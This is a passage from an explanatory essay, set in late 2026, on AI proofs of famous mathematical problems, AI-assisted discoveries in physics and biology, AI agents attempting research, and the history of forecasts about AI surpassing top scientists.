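is never negative when $x \ge -1$. Someone offers a bad proof, which says that $p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$ and that neither factor is negative. Both claims are false, as you can see by trying $x = 0$: $p(0)$ is 1, but the product is −1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

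They also prove that no procedure can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities is in general harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. The proof doesn't rule out faithful translation of ordinary papers.

The mismatch is a good reason not to rely on the written proof's lemmas until someone has checked them, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. Aaronson is scornful of critics who use such discrepancies to argue that AI hasn't solved the problems at all, and he is right to reject their argument.

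The Riemann proof did not have this difficulty at first because there was no written version that could differ from the code. The new explanations introduce it, since a 1,687-page account could be inaccurate even if the code it describes is correct.

### Human groundwork and guidance

All these systems learned from human mathematics, and people posed every problem in the table. For Navier–Stokes, people also found the approach. But Stepanov's proof was available to every number theorist for 57 years. Mathematicians also build on each other's work, and they don't value a proof less for it.

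Alpöge's guidance during the work is a better reason for caution. He is an expert who chose a promising approach and kept guiding Claude, and we don't know whether Claude would have found the proof without him. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what AI can do alone, because most of them reportedly took a single prompt.

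AI companies decide which results to publish, and a list of successes doesn't show how many problems their models tried and failed to solve. Outsiders also can't repeat the runs on a model that OpenAI hasn't released. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that companies were spending millions of dollars' worth of computing on these proofs. But neither the cost nor the unreported failures affect whether a proof is correct.

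On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival proof of the generalized hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find in it. Masullo may still be able to repair the draft.

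### Whether AI has surpassed the best mathematicians

AI has surpassed the best mathematicians on a long list of problems where the task was to prove or disprove a statement that someone else had chosen. The list includes the Unique Games Conjecture, which researchers had built careers around, and the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. Alpöge and a machine share the credit for the Riemann hypothesis, but he says that the machine "far outpaced" him.

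These proofs don't show that AI can solve every problem. No one has settled whether P equals NP, which would mean, roughly, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We also don't know how far this ability extends beyond mathematics. *Understanding AI* suggests that a model might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The results count against the view that AI can only recombine what people have already thought of. Moshkovitz called the new code in the Unique Games proof "alien craziness", and the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis went against what most experts believed. AI is already very good at forming concepts to prove a given statement, which is part of a mathematician's research.

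There is much less evidence about the other parts of a mathematician's job. None of these results shows a machine choosing a question that mathematicians then found worth pursuing, and Cohn thinks that models are still poor at explaining what they find. A paper from late November by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song shows how people and AI can now divide the work. It gives a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, a problem Moshkovitz had spent about two years on. Khanna, Putterman and Song say that AI produced all the main ideas, while they checked and simplified the proof and made it clear enough for others to read.

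## 2025–2026: AI research in the natural sciences and in AI itself

A computer can check a Lean proof that nobody understands, but a biologist has to grow cells and wait to test a new hypothesis, and a physicist may have no way to test a new theory. AI might therefore prove theorems better than anyone and still be a mediocre scientist.

The physicist Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, thinks the AI proofs mean little for the other sciences. He says mathematics was always going to suit machines because, like chess, it has formal rules. That undersells the proofs, since the hard part is choosing among the vast number of ways to apply the rules. His better point is that scientists in other fields usually have to notice something in the world before they can explain it, and nobody can derive mountains or living cells from axioms.

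### Physics on paper

In early 2026 the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger took OpenAI an unsolved problem about gluons, the particles that carry the force binding atomic nuclei together. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), he picked a problem that several physicists had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a stronger internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing them up. Strominger said they might have found a trick themselves the next day, or might never have found one.

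In October Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI for a year, posted a result about the weak nuclear force. Physicists often make calculations manageable by replacing continuous space with a grid of points, but for fifty years they have had trouble doing this for the weak force. Craig proposed a way to extend a 1998 method, and GPT-6 Astra led work on the proof. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Peter Woit, who criticized OpenAI's Yang–Mills claim, finds it interesting that Craig had apparently never published on this subject and was using AI to supply expertise he lacked.

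In both cases, people chose the question. The question was what an accepted theory implies, so they could check the answer without doing an experiment.

### Protein designs

Anthropic has tested its models on designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. A laboratory can measure whether a binder attaches, though this is much slower than checking a proof in Lean. Against a protein called RBX1, 40% of one model's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the designs people had entered in an earlier contest, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*.

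Both figures come from Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the model and the people did not compete at the same time, but the gap is large. Anthropic says in *Claude accelerates protein design* that checking results is more complex and expensive in the life sciences.

### Google's AI co-scientist

In 2025 Google introduced an "AI co-scientist" that proposes hypotheses. A researcher gives it a goal, and several copies of the language model Gemini spend hours or days suggesting ideas, criticizing each other's ideas and ranking them. They can also search the literature and use AlphaFold.

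In one test, Gary Peltz of Stanford tried five drugs for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, on small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue. The system had chosen three of the drugs and Peltz had chosen two. Two of the system's drugs showed promise and neither of his did. This is weak evidence, because if exactly two of the five drugs work, both will be among the system's three 30% of the time by chance. Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* quotes Steven O'Reilly, of the biotech company Alcyomics, who says that all the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis.

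A cleverer test used a question whose answer only a few people knew. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. One family of them turns up in many kinds of bacteria, although each kind of virus can infect only a few. After years of work, the team had found, but not yet published, that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that each tail lets them into different bacteria. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the researchers asked the system how this family spreads so widely, its top suggestion was that the shells take tails from different viruses.

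Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer. But the system had read the 2023 paper in which his team reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. At the time, the team assumed that a shell could take a tail only from a virus in the same cell. They later found that shells can also pick up tails floating outside cells.

The system therefore had less left to work out than the biologists did. It may even have reached the answer because it overlooked the assumption that had misled them. Penadés said that everything it needed was already published, but in separate pieces. Putting the pieces together still took some ability, since other AI systems failed, some even when the team gave them the paper containing the answer.

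Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* stresses that the system took days to reach an idea that had taken the team years. That comparison is unfair to the team, who spent much of their time testing the idea in experiments, while the system only had to suggest it.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery from a search with a much vaguer goal. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave Claude only high-level direction. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

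Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes the search:

1. Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to look through a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.
2. In 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most interesting. That is more than two years of work for a single agent.
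3. One agent noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. It analysed the pattern and wrote a report.
4. The biologists examined the find and tested it in the laboratory.

Nobody yet knows what the system does in nature or whether it can edit genes, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London nonetheless saw it as a real change that Claude had to judge for itself what was interesting. He added that getting from a pattern to useful knowledge takes most of the work.

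A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had already found the same thing. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first noticed the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the RNA molecules that go with them more than a year before the announcement. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and papers to Claude.

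Mestre thinks either that his drafts reached the model through training or, more probably, that people guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He doesn't claim that Anthropic took his work deliberately. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. Nobody outside the company has been able to check the first two claims.

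If Anthropic is right, Mestre's priority barely weakens the evidence of Claude's ability. Penadés counted the machine's match with his own unpublished result as a success, and Claude's match with Mestre's result would be one too. If the drafts did reach the model, the search is much weaker evidence of that ability.

The amount of human help also matters. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. They decided to search for reverse transcriptases, and choosing a good place to look is a large part of discovery.

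### A preprint on quantum gravity

Physicists have no agreed theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime. A common approach applies quantum mechanics to small ripples in a fixed spacetime. This works at low energies, but more exact calculations give infinite answers.

On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI who gave Stanford as his affiliation, posted a preprint that proposes a different approach to uniting relativity and quantum physics. He had worked on it with GPT-6 Astra for months. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* explains the main idea. Light spreading out from one event, such as a flash, and light converging on a later event form two surfaces that enclose a region of spacetime. Chandrasekaran first solves Einstein's equations on the region's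 boundary without quantum mechanics, which leaves fewer independent quantities, and then applies quantum mechanics to those.

He reports a finite answer for the creation and destruction of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual method gives infinity. He also derives the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole,

$$S = \frac{A}{4},$$

where $A$ is the area of the black hole's horizon in the smallest natural units. Entropy here measures how many microscopic arrangements the black hole could have.

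The preprint covers only empty space, makes no prediction that can currently be measured, and relies on one step described as heuristic in a footnote. The Russian technology site iXBT summarizes an analysis by a critic who found a deeper gap. The preprint takes as an axiom that the laws of physics don't depend on the choice of coordinates, as in general relativity, but doesn't show that any consistent theory of the proposed kind meets this requirement.

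Physicists' reactions were mostly hostile. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London thought the preprint solved none of the serious problems. He also had Claude review it, and Claude listed more than ten faults. Woit dismissed the preprint as worthless publicity for OpenAI. Oppenheim works on a rival theory, which could bias him, but that doesn't affect Woit's point that many such claims have failed. Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed by the amount of calculation, which he thought would have taken years without AI.

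Deriving the black hole formula only modestly supports a theory of quantum gravity, because physicists already knew the formula and expect any serious candidate to produce it. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues more generally that a theory earns more credit for predicting a new result than for explaining a known one. String theory and loop quantum gravity are also elaborate mathematical theories, and no experiment has yet confirmed either.

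In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked David Deutsch whether a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain its reasoning would count as AGI. Deutsch said he thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The preprint doesn't come close to passing that test, even if its theory is correct. Chandrasekaran says the scientist's job in such work is to choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge which results matter, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

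### The cost of a bad check

Without an automatic check, generating more ideas can produce mostly mistakes. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which ten are true, and a fairly good reviewer accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The reviewer accepts nine true hypotheses and 99 false ones, so more than 90% of the accepted hypotheses are false. If the 1,000 ideas were instead proofs in Lean, which checks proofs automatically, practically everything that passed would be right.

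An experiment can sort out the 108, but only if somebody has the time and equipment. The measurements may also be hard to interpret. In 2023 Google announced that its GNoME system had helped researchers make about 40 new materials. Robert Palgrave of University College London analysed the results the next year and concluded that none of the materials was new.

AI research ought to suit AI agents much better than biology does, because they can run the experiments on computers, without a laboratory, and many finish within hours. If agents struggle with AI research too, slow experiments can't be the only obstacle.

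### Agents that did the engineering

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this on two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. They gave an agent the main question from each paper, without its method or findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a table of data differs from what a model was trained for.

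The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Each had to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then reviewed the results.

| | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
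| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6, reject | 1 out of 6, strong reject |

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. An older system, Sakana's AI Scientist, failed in 42% of its experiments because of coding mistakes, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

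The agents' first ideas were also good, and the authors recognized them as similar to their own early ones. But the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in the first fourteen hours and then argued that no method of this kind could work. One of the original authors called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

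Neither agent started over, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. They repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

If AI reviewers can recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in training, much as they use automatic checks in mathematics. This experiment can't show whether AI reviewers have that ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

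Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the verdicts were not close, and rerunning one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures. The researchers could not use Anthropic's strongest model, and stronger models have come out since. The original authors had also spent months on their papers, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, since they didn't use all the time they had.

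### The companies' own measures

AI companies report much more impressive figures for AI's role in their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this OpenAI meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

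The companies reported all these figures themselves, and both profit from the belief that their models are improving fast. Outsiders have little to check the figures against. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model, which it said had saved researchers several weeks, but that the 81-page document describing GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this help.

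The figures could still be accurate. A research company has many tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making a training program run faster, and agents have beaten human experts at some of these. Leading such a task is very different from deciding that it is worth doing. The effect on the company's speed may also be smaller than 26% suggests. If that figure were a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while people did the rest at their usual pace, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster.

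### Wolf's objection and Hassabis's test

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) that current models fall short at asking new questions. He had been an excellent student but found he was a mediocre researcher, because he was good at answering questions and had few new ones of his own. He thinks models have the same weakness because training rewards them for giving the expected answer, whereas Copernicus had to reject what nearly every book of his time said. Wolf wanted tests that reward a model for asking a question nobody has thought of, or for doubting something its training data present as settled.

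Part of Wolf's argument has not held up, since AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, contrary to expert opinion. But people had stated that hypothesis, and an AI that can settle such a question may still be unable to identify which questions to raise. The strongest evidence that AI can do so is the enzyme search, in which Claude had to decide what was interesting, but it was choosing among thousands of enzymes of one kind, which is far from raising a new question about biology.

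As a direct test, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed training a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a good test because the model could check its equations against Mercury's orbit, as Einstein did.

How much a success would show depends on what the testers ask the model to do. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. A model told to build a theory of gravity from these would face a very hard problem, but one that someone else had chosen. If it worked out for itself that Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing, it would have done what Wolf says models can't do. An earlier cut-off would make the test even harder.

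Nobody has credibly reported a model that passes this test. Hobbyists and academics have trained small models only on old texts, some with this kind of test in mind, but these models reason far too poorly to develop a theory. A larger model would need much more text than has survived from before 1911, and a single later document in the training data could reveal the answer. The test with Penadés's unpublished result had a similar weakness, since the 2023 paper already contained most of the answer.

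### The whole research job

None of these cases shows a machine doing the whole research job competently, let alone better than the best scientists. Penadés's team and Chandrasekaran chose the questions that their systems worked on, and the researchers did the same in the two conference papers. Where people gave the agents more freedom, the results were a disputed pattern in virus DNA and two rejected papers.

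These are failures of particular models, most of them less than a year old, and they don't point to anything in research that a machine could never do. The agents in the conference experiment mainly lacked the judgement to see that a weak experiment was inconclusive, a fault also common in new doctoral students. Students learn this judgement from supervisors who have seen many projects succeed and fail, but developers don't yet have a comparable training signal for machines.

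## 1988–2026: forecasts that AI will surpass the best scientists

In 1957, Simon forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but he offered no calculation. From the 1980s, forecasters tried to derive their dates from measurable quantities, and many chose the price of computing power.

### Extrapolating the price of hardware

Hans Moravec estimated how much computing the brain does, then used the trend in computer prices to predict when that much would become affordable. In *Mind Children* (1988) he put the brain at 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both came early. Virginia Tech built such a supercomputer for about $5 million in 2003, and in 2020 Microsoft began selling a $499 games console that could do 12 trillion operations a second.

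By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, and he expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. A $2,000 graphics card matched that estimate in 2025. Such forecasts don't depend much on the accuracy of the brain estimate. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, an estimate a thousand times too low makes the forecast only about 20 years too early.

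Ray Kurzweil was less accurate about hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ operations a second by about 2020, but graphics cards at that price performed roughly 4 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second. He also forecast human-level AI by 2029, a date that has not yet passed.

Both men assumed that ability would follow once the hardware was cheap enough. Searle notes in his review in The New York Review of Books that Kurzweil admitted in 1999 that brute force was not enough and that people would also need the "unifying formulas that underlie intelligence". Kurzweil thought people would probably find these formulas within a few decades. He counted about 32 doublings of computing power since the 1940s, a factor of about four billion. That increase alone extends an exhaustive chess search by only about six single moves.

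Computers that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power became available for $1,000 around 2020, but that power alone did not enable them to do science. A hardware forecast is therefore at best a forecast of when affordable computing power, the third step of the argument, will stop being an obstacle.

Shane Legg, who defined machine intelligence with Marcus Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, used hardware trends more carefully. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, he took from Kurzweil's 1999 book the claims that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for decades. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. A learning program can use data to find what nobody knows how to write by hand, so Legg's forecast also covered the fourth step, finding the program.

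### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents name the years by which they think the chance of this will be 10%, 50% and 90%, while others estimate the chance that it will happen within set numbers of years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

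| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The second column gives forecast dates for when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the latest survey, this date is 56 years later than the one for every task. It should be no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better could do every occupation too. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Because the wording of a question can move a date by half a century, the trend within one column is more informative than any single date in it.

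The latest round has other weaknesses. About 10% of the 19,874 invited researchers responded, and AI Impacts used 1,580 of the responses. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts released the results in September 2026.

The surveys also ask about specific achievements, which makes the forecasts easier to check. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could build a payment website from scratch, and the same chance that it could fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents can now do both.

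The researchers were far too cautious about mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, around 2050. Models that have since won Olympiad gold and proved famous conjectures have almost certainly passed that point, about 25 years early. The researchers also expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals around 2059, "including generating the theorems to prove". AI has already proved such theorems, but nobody has shown that it can also generate them.

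### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, as well as superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more, and another quarter at around 30% or less. AI met the condition in 2026 with the Navier–Stokes proof, even if people supplied the approach.

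The panel's 2026 survey set the bar much higher, at an AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such an AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' forecasts imply a 40% chance of such an AI by 2050.

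The superforecasters also expected faster progress in programming. They gave 2028 as the year when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts gave 2030 and the public gave 2037.

Some of the panel's figures are easy to misread, and comments on *Introducing LEAP* record a correction to one. The institute had reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of panelists would later say that progress had been rapid. A panelist who is sure that 23% of the panel will say so may think the chance of rapid progress is close to zero.

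### How definitions move the date

A forecaster who expects steady progress on every ability will still give a later date if the definition is more demanding. Suppose a definition requires ten separate abilities, and the forecaster gives each a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. If the chances are independent, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the forecaster's median date for meeting the definition would be after 2040.

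Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including the invention of new scientific theories. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. His well-known date of 2028 is for minimal AGI, so by his estimate a machine that rivals great scientists would come in the early 2030s.

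The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts what AI will be able to do separately from how much people will use it. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that at least another ten years will pass before AI actually does half of them.

### Amodei, Anthropic and other company leaders

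In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei described "powerful AI" as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It would prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, and work on its own for days or weeks at a time. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

AI has done the first of these things. As for novels, Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, wrote in *AI #196* in late November that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. The agents that spent days on AI research in the conference experiment produced two rejected papers. So no publicly known system fit the whole description in early December 2026. But Amodei said only that powerful AI *could* come in 2026, so no outcome would have proved him wrong.

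Anthropic made a riskier forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it *expected* powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. By its description, such AI must match or exceed Nobel laureates in most disciplines, including biology, engineering and mathematics. The deadline has not passed, but to meet it, Anthropic would need to show within a few months that its models can do in the laboratory sciences what Claude did with the Riemann hypothesis.

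In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, also of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He admitted that he sometimes used urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to discount his dates a little.

Alexandr Wang of Meta thinks AI has already reached the forecast level of intelligence. In Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argues that proving the Riemann hypothesis is harder than nearly anything people do in other fields, so a lack of raw intelligence can't be what holds AI back there. His argument assumes that difficulty is a single scale, with a hard proof ranked above a good experiment. The conference experiment suggests otherwise,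 because its agents did the difficult engineering but failed to see that a small test was inconclusive.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027, which many readers took as the group's prediction, was only the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and other members of the team had later medians.

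The most likely year and the median year can differ. If a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 25% to 2027 and 20% to 2028, and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027. The median is 2028, because that is when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* gives the new dates as the early 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already claimed victory in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, writing that AGI was not coming in 2027 and probably not this decade.

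The model relied on time horizons. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, measures these by how long its tasks take a skilled person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what horizon would amount to fully automated coding. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the extra half doubles every six months, they will be three times as fast after a year and nine times as fast after two. The forecast depends heavily on whether the doubling continues.

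On 5 November 2026, METR reported on 11 weeks spent examining Anthropic's internal work. It estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team was surprised, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

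The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, able to do every part of AI research, went from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

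METR's report is the best outside evidence so far of AI speeding up AI research, but it has serious gaps. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and it measured progress mainly by benchmark scores. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Staff using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive with it. If they were right, the company's overall progress should have sped up by far more than a factor of two, unless something else was holding it back.

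In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can grade. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam has little data from Anthropic, and METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined. But his evidence is closer to scientists' daily work, and is a good reason not to treat the 2027 forecast as settled.

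### Sceptics and the bet with Brundage

Around the end of 2024, Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins. On financial grounds alone, Brundage would need to be more than 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth taking.

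Three of the ten tasks require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement. Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two of the ten, so it has to complete at least one of these three. The judges might count a mathematical proof as a Nobel-calibre discovery, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably not qualify because Alpöge guided the work. Some of OpenAI's October proofs, which reportedly took a single prompt, would be more likely to qualify.

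The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was another decade away. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that a "magnitude 9 earthquake" was shaking his profession, as Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* He could be impressed by coding agents and still expect AGI to take a decade. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence. Proofs in mathematics can't refute this claim about method, because his main complaint is that such models understand the physical world poorly.

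### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of forecasters

In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*) that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve some high-profile ones. He was right about the direction, and OpenAI released hundreds of results within a year. But he thought the Riemann hypothesis was different. He said in a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI that mathematicians prized it because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or an undiscovered connection. In October he said people should not expect a proof before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, but one appeared about five weeks later.

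Forecasters outside mathematics did little better. Mowshowitz records that Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, put the date for a proof in the 2040s in July and still at 2035 a week before the announcement. He adds that many users don't update their predictions, so the community's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

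That last forecast was not necessarily a mistake, since about one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen. The forecasts together are harder to excuse, because they all erred in the same direction.

A few people did expect it. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. The bet didn't require AI to find the proof. In a July story, a writer called Myk even named the day the Lean and Mathlib organizations endorsed the proof, 21 November 2026. In the same story, AI also overturns Gödel's theorem the following February. Some predictions will match by luck when there are so many.

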